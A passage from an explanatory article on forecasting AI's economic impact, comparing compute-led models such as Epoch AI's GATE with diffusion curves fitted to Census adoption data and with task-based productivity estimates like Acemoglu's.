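| 0 | 10²⁷ | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10²⁸ | 16.9% | 5% |
| 4 | 10³¹ | 52.5% | 16.9% |
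| 7 | 10³⁴ | 88.1% | 52.5% |
| 8 | 10³⁵ | 100% | 64.4% |
| 11 | 10³⁸ | 100% | 100% |

In the middle stretch of the curve, the difference between the last two columns is

points lost = points per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year × years of lag

or 11.9 × 1 × 3, about 36 points. If effective compute only tripled each year, the same three-year lag would cost 17 points, and use at 10³¹ FLOP would be 35.5%. The faster a forecaster expects compute to grow, the more the lag matters at any given moment. A forecast of very rapid progress therefore needs a careful assumption about adoption more than a forecast of slow progress does.

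The table shifts the curve three years later without changing its shape, which is too simple in at least two ways. In GATE, part of the output from automation pays for more chips, so if use came later, that money would come later too. A planner who foresaw the delay would also have less reason to invest early. Both effects would make compute grow more slowly than in the table.

The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that the lag may also shrink as AI becomes more advanced, which would make AI's impact grow faster than its capabilities. If the lag in the table falls from three years in year 4 to one year in year 7, use rises from 16.9% to 76.3%, a gain of 59 points, while capability gains only 36 points. A forecaster who extended the slow adoption trend from year 4 would greatly underestimate use in year 7.

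The three-year lag is only an example, and the next section covers the lags of earlier technologies. Adding a lag to GATE should be fairly easy in principle because, according to the paper, any function from compute to automation could replace the default.

### Default results and add-ons

Epoch AI's March 2025 article announcing *GATE* reported three main results. Investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level then. The world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to research. Economic growth during automation would be 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

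Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30%, their threshold for "explosive", requires AI to automate around 50% to 70% of tasks. They explain in a note that full automation means AI can perform every task, not that it actually does. The growth figures still assume that digital workers start as soon as the planner wants them, so slower adoption would change both the dates and the growth rates.

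Some of the default results are hard to believe. The planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, which is 50 times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate project. World growth reaches 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the outputs are conditional on the assumptions and are not its own forecasts, and that the general patterns are more reliable than the numbers. The program that searches for the planner's best choices can also produce errors, so Epoch AI recommends changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

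Epoch AI offers three optional additions that make the simulation less aggressive.

**Labour reallocation frictions.** By default in GATE, people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining tasks. In the alternative setting, they never move. The choice matters because tasks in GATE are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The tasks that only people can do therefore limit how much the others can add to output.

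Suppose that AI provides unlimited labour for a third of all tasks in an economy that previously had no automation, and that the stock of buildings and machines stays the same. With GATE's default parameters, output rises by 50% if the displaced workers stay idle, and by about 95% if they spread evenly over the remaining tasks. The real outcome would fall somewhere in between, and GATE has no setting for that.

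**Investor uncertainty.** The planner normally knows in advance how much automation each level of compute will bring. With this addition, the planner considers several possible curves from compute to automation. The curves are identical at first, but all except one level off before full automation. Potlogea and Ho used a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. The planner learns whether it stops there only when compute passes that point, which makes large early investments riskier.

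This uncertainty is about what AI will be able to do, not whether customers will want it. It also cannot represent a permanent ceiling on adoption, because the true curve always reaches 100%.

**R&D externalities.** Companies that pay for research don't collect all of its benefits, so they do less of it than would be best for everyone. GATE models this with a "wedge". With a wedge of 10, the planner plans as if each dollar of research had the effect of ten cents, and doesn't revise the plan when the results are better than assumed.

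The wedge alone barely changes the initial investment. Together with investor uncertainty, it cuts AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above actual spending. With all three additions, the economy grows 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

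The three additions therefore slow the forecast considerably, but they don't test it against slow adoption. Two make the planner invest less, and the third keeps displaced workers from moving. In all three, AI still starts doing a task as soon as it is capable and the benefits exceed the costs.

### The missing legal and social frictions

Critics object that GATE leaves out the frictions people usually cite when they doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly. A hospital may have to get an AI system approved, an insurer may refuse to cover the system's mistakes, a profession may lobby to reserve work for its members, and customers may prefer a person. Without these frictions, GATE can show what would happen if the world used AI wherever it was profitable, but not how close the world will come to doing so.

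Potlogea and Ho accept that GATE doesn't explicitly model diffusion, or the robots that manual work would require. They reply that no single model can include every bottleneck, and that a modeller who keeps adding bottlenecks until the growth rate looks reasonable may be fitting the model to the answer they expect. They also point out that GATE leaves out things that could speed up growth. It has no technological progress outside AI, and it doesn't allow AI to improve its own software so quickly that progress no longer depends on more chips or rapid economic growth.

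The warning about forcing the answer is fair, but only when the modeller chooses the friction by looking at the growth rate. A forecaster can instead estimate an adoption lag from adoption data, put it into the model, and accept the growth rate that results. The missing sources of growth are also a weak reason to leave out the lag. Faster progress outside AI would raise output, but it wouldn't show what share of tasks people had handed over to AI by a given year.

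The gap between GATE's investment and real investment may be evidence of frictions. Potlogea and Ho list expected regulatory barriers to adoption among the possible reasons for the gap, along with the risk of heavy taxes and the cost of automating physical work. They cannot say which reason matters most, and they still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. However, if investors expect customers to adopt AI slowly, their lower spending may be sensible and GATE's level of investment may be too high.

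Golub pointed out in his review that GATE keeps the relation between human and AI work fixed, although AI that helps experienced staff today might later supervise or replace them. He suspected many of the model's qualitative predictions could be fragile if that relation changed over time or differed across the economy. He also asked for a clearer account of why larger models should make difficult tasks cheaper, when companies generally charge the most per token for their largest models. A task might still cost less if the larger model needed fewer tokens, but that is an empirical question, and the answer affects which tasks are worth automating.

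### When compute is a good guide to use

Despite these problems, forecasters can use a relation between compute and capability to make a reasoned guess about when models will be able to perform tasks that none can perform yet. Adoption surveys cannot support such a guess because they cover only the AI that exists now.

*GATE* supports this approach with some history. In 1976, the computer scientist Hans Moravec estimated that the part of the human brain that handles vision had 1.6 million times the processing power of the computer vision systems of the time. At the rate chips were improving, closing that gap would take about 40 years, until 2016, and computer vision did become impressive around then. Later work on scaling laws found that simple functions of a language model's size and training data predict its performance well. A single successful forecast could be luck, and the scaling laws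 concern performance on tests. Both support inferring capability from compute, but they provide little evidence about how much a capable model will be used.

Compute also limits how many digital workers people can run. A compute-led forecast can therefore rule out diffusion-led forecasts that exceed this limit, even if it cannot show how much of the capacity customers will want.

The method should work best when the user is an AI developer. A company that wants its own models to write code or run experiments already has the product and the technical staff, and it decides how much compute the work gets. In Davidson's model, the feedback from AI to AI research depends mostly on this kind of use, so slow adoption in hospitals or law firms would weaken that feedback less than it would weaken GATE's forecast of world output.

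Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, divides the leading AI developer's compute among uses such as training, experiments, generating training data, serving customers and running AI researchers. GATE's planner, by contrast, divides the whole world's compute between training and inference. Dean expected the leading developer to shift its emphasis between 2024 and 2027 from initial training runs and outside customers to generating data and automating research. He estimated that about 6% of the company's compute in 2027 could run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times the speed of human thought.

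In that forecast, the company itself is the main user, so usage can grow enormously and the number of customers hardly matters. A forecaster interested in the pace of AI research can reasonably derive much of that usage from compute and the company's priorities. For everyone else's usage, Dean's division shows how much compute the company might set aside for customers, but a forecaster still has to estimate how many customers there will be and what they will use it for.

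## Fitting an adoption curve

Diffusion-led forecasters usually estimate the number of future users by fitting an S-shaped curve to past adoption figures and extending it. The arithmetic is easy, but the adoption ceiling is hard to choose because the early part of a curve contains very little information about where it will level off.

### Logistic, Bass and Gompertz curves

A logistic curve describes a technology that spreads from users to non-users. If F is the share of the population using it at time t,

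F = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling. The growth rate r applies while users are still rare, so with r = 0.4 a year, use at first grows by about 49% a year. The midpoint t₀ is the date when use reaches half of the ceiling and is growing fastest. As a rate of change, the same curve is

dF/dt = r × F × (1 − F/K)

Growth in percentage terms therefore slows steadily as use approaches the ceiling. A third version is the most convenient for fitting by hand:

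ln(F ÷ (K − F)) = r(t − t₀)

The log-odds on the left side rise in a straight line with slope r, so two readings and an assumed ceiling are enough to draw it.

A logistic curve cannot start from zero, because there would be no users for others to copy. Frank Bass, who studied sales of new products, dealt with this in 1969 by adding people who adopt on their own. His equation, the starting point for the many variants that Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey, is

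dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which the remaining people would adopt without influence from users. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how much their adoption rate rises as F grows. Multiplying F by m, the eventual number of adopters, gives the number of users, so m is the ceiling.

Suppose p is 0.02 and q is 0.4 a year. At launch, the remaining people adopt at a rate of 2% a year. Once a quarter of the market has adopted, the rate is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 12% a year, and because three quarters of the market remains, new users amount to 9% of the market a year. Starting from zero, the solution is

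F = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

and new adoption peaks after ln(q/p) ÷ (p + q) years, or about seven years in this example. With p at zero and a few users to begin with, the Bass curve becomes a logistic curve with r = q.

Bass modelled first purchases, so his equation doesn't account for people who stop using the product. Most AI surveys measure current use, which does depend on how many people stop. Langrené and colleagues describe a version of the model that subtracts a fixed share of users in each period. If users in the example quit at a rate of 10% a year, use levels off at about 77% of the market, even though everyone in the market is willing to try the product. A ceiling fitted to current use therefore reflects both people who quit and people who never start.

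The Gompertz curve is

F = K × e^(−b × e^(−ct))

where b sets the starting level and c sets how quickly growth fades. It grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for the logistic. A Gompertz curve fits better when growth fades early and the remaining users arrive over a long tail. This could happen if enthusiasts sign up immediately while everyone else waits for training, equipment or permission. To choose between the two, a forecaster can assume a ceiling, plot ln(F ÷ (K − F)) and −ln(−ln(F/K)) against time, and see which is closer to a straight line. The comparison is not very informative until use has passed the middle of the curve.

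### An example from two Census readings

The US Census Bureau's question about AI in any business function gave a reading of about 18% of firms in late 2025 and 22% about eight months later. With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic forecast for three years after the second reading takes five steps:

1. The log-odds at the first reading are ln(0.18 ÷ 0.82) = −1.516.
2. At the second reading they are ln(0.22 ÷ 0.78) = −1.266.
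3. They rose by 0.251 in eight months, so r is 0.376 a year.
4. Three years is 4.5 times as long as eight months, so they rise by another 1.128, to −0.138.
5. The share of firms is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^0.138), or 46.6%.

With a ceiling of 30%, the share of firms is 12 points below the ceiling at the first reading and 8 points below at the second. The log-odds are ln(0.18 ÷ 0.12) = 0.405 and ln(0.22 ÷ 0.08) = 1.012, so r is 0.909 a year. Three years after the second reading, the log-odds reach 3.739 and the share is 0.30 ÷ (1 + e^−3.739), or 29.3%. Both curves pass through both readings.

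Other curves through the same readings give the following shares of firms in mid-2029. The Bass curve needs one more number, so the table assumes that use started from zero three years before the first reading, around the release of ChatGPT. (Some firms used AI before then, so this is only an illustration.)

| Ceiling | Logistic | Gompertz | Bass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 60% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
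| 100% | 47% | 42% | 39% |

Changing the ceiling moves the logistic forecast by 17 points. Changing the type of curve moves the forecast by at most about seven.

Rounding matters almost as much as the ceiling. A published 18% could be anything from 17.5% to 18.5%, and 22% could be 21.5% to 22.5%. With a ceiling of 100%, the rounded figures are consistent with adoption of anywhere from 39% to 54% after three years. With a ceiling of 30%, the range is only 28.5% to 29.7%, because adoption is close to the ceiling by then in either case. More decimal places would help only a little, because with about 20,000 replies to each survey, chance alone can move a reading by around half a point in either direction, even if the sample is perfectly random.

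The newest readings show how unstable such a forecast is. For early October 2026, both logistic curves predicted about 23%, but the Census figure was 24.6%. Redrawing the logistic curve that has a 100% ceiling through the first reading on the broader question (17.3% in November 2025) and the October reading gives close to 60% in October 2029. Two more months of data have raised the forecast by more than ten points.

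### Why early data barely identify the ceiling

A logistic curve has three parameters, so two readings cannot determine them all. Additional early readings are of limited help, because the ceiling can be estimated only from how growth slows. Percentage growth is r × (1 − F/K), where r is the initial growth rate, F is current adoption and K is the ceiling. Between 18% and 22% adoption, growth falls from about 31% to 29% a year if the ceiling is 100%, and from 36% to 24% if the ceiling is 30%. To tell the two ceilings apart, a forecaster must measure how much growth changed within eight months, using readings that each have an error of half a percentage point or more.

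The problem is worse earlier in the curve. When 2% of firms use a technology, a ceiling of 100% lowers the growth rate by 2% from its initial value, and a ceiling of 30% lowers it by about 7%. Both ceilings can fit the early data almost equally well with slightly different values of r.

Bass's original method of fitting his curve has the same weakness. As Langrené and colleagues explain, he regressed new adopters in each period on the cumulative number of adopters, S, and on its square:

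new adopters = pm + (q − p) × S − (q/m) × S²

The forecaster estimates the three coefficients and solves for p, q and m. The estimate of the ceiling, m, depends on the squared term, which is tiny while S is small compared with m and is easily obscured by noise in the data. Later researchers found that this regression also tends to underestimate imitation, and many now fit the curve directly by nonlinear least squares. That removes some bias, but early data still contain little information about the ceiling. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (Alpay and Alpay, 2025) derives a similar result for a different adoption model. When the data cover only one end of the curve, estimates of that model's two rates become strongly correlated, so many combinations fit about equally well. Collecting both early and late data is the recommended remedy, but the late data don't exist yet when an early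 forecast is made.

A forecaster can bring in outside evidence instead. Bayesian methods start from the range of p and q seen in similar products and adjust it as new data arrive. The forecaster can also check the ceiling against groups with higher adoption. Use among companies with 250 or more employees has already passed 40%, so a ceiling of 30% is too low for them. A 30% ceiling is still possible for firms as a whole, because nearly all are small, but only if most small firms never adopt.

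### When the ceiling moves

All three curves assume a fixed ceiling, which suits a product that stays the same, such as a refrigerator, but AI products change as they spread. A small shop with no use for a chatbot that drafts text might want an agent that does its bookkeeping, which adds possible users. A law firm that already uses AI for summaries might also use it to review contracts, which adds possible tasks. The ceiling on the share of firms can't exceed 100%, but the ceiling on the share of tasks or work hours could keep rising for a long time.

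ChatGPT's early growth shows how a single curve can fail. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. An S-curve fitted to those figures would probably have set the ceiling far too low, since ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. The counts may define users differently, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

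Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, put a moving ceiling into equations. Each technology in their model grows logistically towards its own ceiling, and that ceiling rises when related technologies are, in total, more developed than the technology itself:

growth of y = r × y × (1 − y/u)

growth of u = σ × (total development of related technologies − y), or zero if that is negative

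Here y is the technology's level of development or demand, u is its ceiling and σ is the strength of its neighbours' influence. A technology that seems to have levelled off can therefore start growing again. The model is theoretical and describes technologies, not users. Because the ceiling can never fall, it can't account for the effect of a ban or a loss of trust.

For adoption data, the usual remedy is to add several curves together, one for each generation of the technology. With two logistic curves,

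F = K₁ ÷ (1 + e^(−r₁(t − t₁))) + K₂ ÷ (1 + e^(−r₂(t − t₂)))

Suppose that chatbot adoption follows the curve fitted above, with a ceiling of 30% of firms, and that AI agents add a second curve with another 30% ceiling, a growth rate of 1.5 a year and a midpoint in mid-2029. In mid-2029, chatbots contribute 29% and agents 15%, for a total of 44%, which is close to the single curve with a ceiling of 100%. In mid-2026, the agent curve adds only 0.3 points, which rounding in a Census reading would hide. The data therefore cannot confirm or refute the assumption about agents, although it contributes a third of the mid-2029 forecast.

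Successive curves can also overfit. Two logistic curves have six parameters and three have nine, enough to fit any bump in a short series as if it were a new generation of technology. In the Census data, for example, a forecaster could fit a steep second curve to the jump caused by the change of wording, and then expect more such jumps. As Alpay and Alpay note, a sum of rising curves can only rise, so it could not reproduce the fall in AI use at work between the second quarter and August 2026.

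Forecasters can limit overfitting by giving every generation the same speed parameters. In Norton and Bass's 1987 model, included in the survey by Langrené and colleagues, each generation follows the same Bass curve from its own launch date, adds new users and takes over users of the previous generation. The forecaster estimates p and q once and then needs only a market size for each generation. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (Barr, 2026) instead uses three logistic waves, each with its own steepness and midpoint. Barr can update one wave without changing the others, but some of the values are assumptions. For instance, he sets the third wave 30% less steep than the second because tests of AI agents suggested that they could do little unsupervised work in production.

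The forecaster should choose launch dates from product releases before looking at the adoption data. An extra curve is worth keeping only if it improves predictions of readings left out of the fit.

### How quickly earlier technologies spread

Early AI data fit many possible adoption curves, so forecasters often estimate the speed of adoption from past technologies. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and that newer technologies arrived faster. That average includes poor countries and inventions as old as the steamship, and it measures when a technology reached a country, so it is a poor estimate of the delay between a model's release and its use in an American office.

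Computers and the internet are closer comparisons. Bick and colleagues, who run the American survey of workers described earlier, measured adoption from the release of each technology's first mass-market product. About 20% of people used the internet after two years, and about 20% used personal computers after three. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 44.6% used generative AI. At work, however, it spread only about as fast as the personal computer had. The comparison favours AI in one respect, because most people already owned the computers and phones they needed to use it.

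*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found much faster adoption at Middlebury College in Vermont. Fewer than 10% of students used AI for academic work before spring 2023, about 39% did by that autumn, and 82.5% did by the winter of 2024–25. Only about a quarter of the students answered the survey, but a separate student-run survey found a similar 85.2%. Contractor and Reyes suggest that adoption was fast because students could use AI for free on devices they already had, and because it replaced several separate tools for tutoring, proofreading and summarising.

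Contractor and Reyes contrast this with the S-shaped curves of most technologies, although the three figures are close to a steep logistic curve with r around 1.9 a year, about five times the rate in the Census example. Applying one group's rate to another is therefore risky, since students can decide for themselves while firms need managers to agree. Even among students, daily use was only 10.6%, far below adoption.

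### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that each stage between a new capability and society's adaptation to it has its own speed limit, so faster progress in the first stage doesn't remove the limits in the others. As an example, Narayanan notes that replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor brought little benefit until the owner reorganised the factory around electricity.

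Much of the evidence concerns the difference between access and use. Narayanan cites an early survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. By August 2026, the share of work hours was still only 5.3%, according to Bick and colleagues. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

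The reasoning-model figure also supports the opposite conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chooses automatically when to reason. Users no longer had to learn to make that choice themselves. Some of what looks like slow human adaptation may therefore be poor design, which a company can fix for all its users at once.

Critics make a broader version of this point: AI reaches people through their existing phones, browsers and office software, so it can spread without the years of laying cables and installing machines that earlier technologies required. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies can now deliver a new capability to everyone immediately, but think this makes diffusion only slightly faster. People still have to learn what the capability is good for, and organisations still have to change their procedures.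 American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The student data suggest that diffusion is more than slightly faster among individuals who can act alone, but for organisations, the low share of work hours fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better.

Other critics think that AI will become capable enough to overcome the obstacles. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself rapidly within 2 to 10 years, and that the resulting systems will make today's estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the technology, in regulation and institutions, so a better technical design cannot remove them. They admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their essay,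 illustrates why real-world testing matters by comparing the chess program AlphaZero, which surpassed all human players after three hours of playing against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which had to be proven in field trials and took about 20 years to develop.

The speed of adoption doesn't determine how large the eventual change will be. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that change can be slow and still be abnormal. A forecaster can therefore use a low growth rate (r) without assuming a low ceiling or modest effects.

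### Slow diffusion or missing capability?

In February 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel challenged the idea of a diffusion lag in *Dario Amodei*, an interview with the head of Anthropic. He called diffusion "cope", an excuse people give when a model cannot do the work. He argued that AI should be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it can read all the company's documents in minutes, copies can share what they know, and a company that has tested one copy can use more of the same. Firms still hire people despite the trouble of recruiting them, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages worldwide. Patel therefore suspects that current AI lacks something essential, particularly the ability to learn on the job over months.

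Amodei described what he sees among customers as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". Individual developers and start-ups adopt products like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before large companies do, even though installing them is equally easy for both. At a large company, legal and security staff have to approve the product, leaders have to justify the expense, and someone has to plan the rollout to thousands of developers. Amodei guessed that AI at the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" could take one or two years to produce trillions of dollars in revenue, and at most five, though he doubted it would take that long.

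Amodei and Patel each have a point. Claude Code's uneven spread is good evidence of a real lag in adoption, because the product has the same capabilities in every company. Amodei sells Claude Code, though, so his view of its prospects deserves somewhat less weight. His example is also a product that already works well, while Patel's objection is about jobs that AI cannot yet do from start to finish. AI can help with its own deployment by reading documents and rewriting old software, but it cannot approve its own security review or accept legal responsibility for its mistakes.

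In terms of the curve, Patel thinks the current ceiling is low, and Amodei thinks the growth rate r is high but limited. Early adoption data cannot settle the disagreement, because a low ceiling with fast growth and a high ceiling with slower growth would fit the same data. Better evidence would come from comparing firms that have the same product, as Amodei does, or from testing whether AI can complete the whole job, as Patel asks.

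### The case for starting from adoption data

The case for diffusion-led forecasting is strongest over short periods. One year after the second Census reading, the logistic curves with ceilings of 30% and 100% give adoption of 26% and 29%. After three years, they are 17 percentage points apart. A forecaster can therefore predict next year's adoption mostly from recent data, without a theory of what AI will be able to do. Forecasts for later years need separate evidence for the ceiling, some of which can come from estimates of future capability.

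Adoption data also help forecasters avoid assuming that people will use something because it is better. Langrené and colleagues cite the standard example of the Dvorak keyboard, which its inventor introduced in 1932 as a more efficient layout than QWERTY. It never caught on, even after computers removed the mechanical reason for QWERTY. A forecast based only on the keyboard's performance would have been badly wrong.

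Even a company that expects very rapid progress in AI has to plan around uncertain adoption. Amodei told Patel that he is less certain about how quickly AI will spread through the economy than about the technology itself. Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two ahead. Amodei said that if it bought enough compute for revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, and that growth came a year late, the company would go bankrupt.

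## Estimating which tasks will be worth giving to AI

An adoption curve needs a ceiling, and early adoption data barely reveal it. Economists have another way to estimate one. They go through the economy task by task, and ask which tasks AI could do and which of those would cost less with AI than without it. The result also gives an estimate of the effect on output:

productivity gain = share of output in exposed tasks × share of those tasks adopted profitably × cost saving per task

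A task is exposed if AI could technically perform it or help with it. Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

### Why the three numbers multiply

The formula comes from a theorem the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of the economy becomes slightly more efficient, the whole economy's productivity rises by that improvement multiplied by the part's share of output.

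Suppose an economy spends $100 billion on production. Exposed tasks account for $25 billion, and firms find it profitable to give AI a fifth of them, worth $5 billion. If AI makes those tasks 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same goods for $99 billion. The remaining $1 billion of labour and equipment can produce something else, so productivity has risen by about 1%, which is 25% × 20% × 20%.

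Hulten's theorem leaves out the extra gain firms could get by rearranging production around the cheaper tasks, because that gain is tiny when the saving is small. It is not tiny when the saving is large. If tasks that make up 40% of costs became half as expensive, the formula would give a gain of 20%. Even with the same mix of tasks, the economy could produce 25% more (1 ÷ 0.8), and rearranging production would add to that. The formula also assumes that displaced workers find other work, and it omits new products and faster research.

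### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is the best-known use of the formula. The paper first circulated as a draft in April 2024, and its estimate covers ten years.

For exposure, Acemoglu used ratings of how much of each task a language model could do. Weighted by pay, about 20% of the economy was exposed. He took the profitable share, 23%, from a study of computer vision. For the saving, he averaged two experiments, one in which writers worked 40% faster with ChatGPT and one in which customer-support staff completed 14% more tasks. The average is 27%, but labour is only a little over half of the cost of the exposed tasks, so the saving on the total cost is smaller. The calculation is then

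- 20% × 23% = 4.6% of output in tasks worth giving to AI
- 27% × 53.5% = 14.4% saved on those tasks
- 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% more output from the same labour and capital

Spread over ten years, 0.66% is about 0.07 percentage points of growth a year. Many articles still give 0.71%, the figure in the draft's abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If the other two numbers are unchanged, 0.71% implies a saving of about 15.4% per task.

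Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context and nobody can score the outcome objectively, so AI has less to learn from. After allowing for this, he lowered his estimate to less than 0.53%.

### Where the 23% comes from

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a firm would save money by replacing workers with a computer vision system, which interprets images. They found 420 tasks in the O*NET database that computer vision could in principle do, such as inspecting products for defects. People familiar with each task estimated how accurate a worker has to be and how much extra training data would cost.

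The study then compared the cost of the system over five years (engineering, data, training, maintenance and running costs) with what the firm pays its workers over the same period for the time they spend on the task. It discounted later amounts by 5% a year. The task was worth automating only if the system cost less.

For example, suppose a bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients takes about 6% of their time, so a camera that spots spoiled food could save roughly $14,000 a year in wages. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that a system would cost $1.765 million to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. If the savings include employee benefits as well as wages, a bakery would need about 150 bakers to recover the engineering costs alone.

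Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US non-farm businesses, and automation was cheaper than human labor for tasks representing 23% of that pay. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised the share to 33% at most. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, it reached 49%. If one system could serve every firm in the country, the share would be 88%.

The 23% describes what was worth automating at the costs of the time, so it isn't a forecast. Svanberg and colleagues simulated later years separately and found that half of the exposed pay would be worth automating by 2026 if system costs fell by 50% a year. If costs fell by only 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Using 23% for a whole decade, as Acemoglu did, therefore means assuming that costs hardly fall or that something else offsets the decline.

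### From cameras to language models

Applying the 23% to language models also assumes that each firm pays for its own system. That was reasonable for a camera on a production line, but a firm can use a chatbot for a monthly fee, and the developer spreads the cost of building it over millions of customers. In the vision study, even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Nearly a quarter of US employers now use AI, and most of them are small, so high fixed costs are clearly not stopping them from using it. But using a chatbot is a much smaller step than replacing a worker.

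Svanberg and colleagues expected the economics of vision models to carry over to language models, with some differences. They noted that language models generalise better across contexts and that firms already hold plenty of text for adapting them. But many tasks depend on knowledge that only the firm has. One manufacturer in their case studies wanted to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no general model could have learned the whole catalogue. Svanberg and colleagues left open what fraction of language tasks can be done without adapting a model to the firm, and how well their findings carry over depends heavily on that fraction.

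Acemoglu's formula also combines figures for two different uses of AI. The 23% is the share of tasks for which a machine could replace the worker entirely, while the 27% saving comes from experiments in which AI assisted the worker. Assisting workers may be worthwhile for more tasks than replacing them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by part of the same team, allows for this by letting firms in its model automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. About 11% of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating when each firm acted alone, mostly through partial automation, and the share rose sharply when firms shared systems. The follow-up used a new survey and cost model, so the 11% doesn't show that automation has become less attractive since 2024.

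Doubling and quadrupling the adopted share shows how much depends on it. Two of the alternative cases in the vision study come close to these values:

| Share adopted | Closest case in the vision study | Output in affected tasks | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | Each firm builds its own system | 4.6% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| 46% | Free data and computing, small engineering team (49%) | 9.2% | 1.3% | 0.13 |
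| 92% | One system serves the whole economy (88%) | 18.4% | 2.6% | 0.26 |

The larger gains are probably somewhat too high, because the last tasks to become worth giving to AI are those where it is barely cheaper than a person. Still, the 23% is only part of the reason Acemoglu's estimate is low. Even if AI were used for nearly every exposed task, his other numbers would imply a gain of only 2.6% in a decade.

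### How other forecasters set the adopted share

**Penn Wharton Budget Model.** *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) kept the 23% but doubled the exposed share to 40%. Arnon and Acemoglu used the same ratings, which sort tasks by how much of the work AI could do. Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do at least 90%. Arnon also counted those where it could do 50% to 90%, because he thought Acemoglu had misread that category's score of 0.5 as meaning 50% of the work. Arnon's reading seems better because it follows the original definitions.

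Arnon then added a fourth factor, the share of profitable tasks that firms have handed over to AI by a given year. He estimated its path from the spread of personal computers, the internet, cloud computing and smartphones, each of which reached 40% to 50% of workers within about ten years and then slowed. He projects that AI's contribution to annual TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.09 in 2027, peak at about 0.2 in 2032 and then fade. This version estimates whether a task is worth giving to AI separately from how quickly firms hand it over, whereas a single adopted share combines the two.

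Economists at the OECD based their estimates of AI adoption on how earlier technologies spread. Filippucci, Gal and Schief's slides, *Miracle or Myth?* (2025), use adoption paths of 23% and 40% and a gain of 30% per task. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (OECD, 2025) gives the benchmarks as increases in adoption of 23 percentage points for electricity, 40 for computers and the internet, and 60 for mobile phones.

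The lowest of these figures equals Acemoglu's 23%, but it measures how widely a technology spread, while his measures the share of tasks that would be profitable to give to AI. Multiplying the spread of AI by exposure assumes that adopters use AI for all their exposed tasks. The task-by-task survey by Bick and colleagues suggests that they don't.

Goldman Sachs economists estimated in 2023 that AI could automate about a quarter of work tasks in the United States. They expected it to raise annual labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years after adoption became widespread. The estimate has no fixed start date, so a forecaster has to assume one. If adoption became widespread in 2030, the gains would run to 2040, and weak productivity growth in 2026 would not be evidence against the estimate.

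### Putting the estimates on one basis

These figures use two measures of productivity, and some are annual growth rates while others are total gains. A gain of g points a year for ten years raises the level of productivity by (1 + g/100)¹⁰ − 1, so 0.6 points a year gives a total gain of 6.2%.

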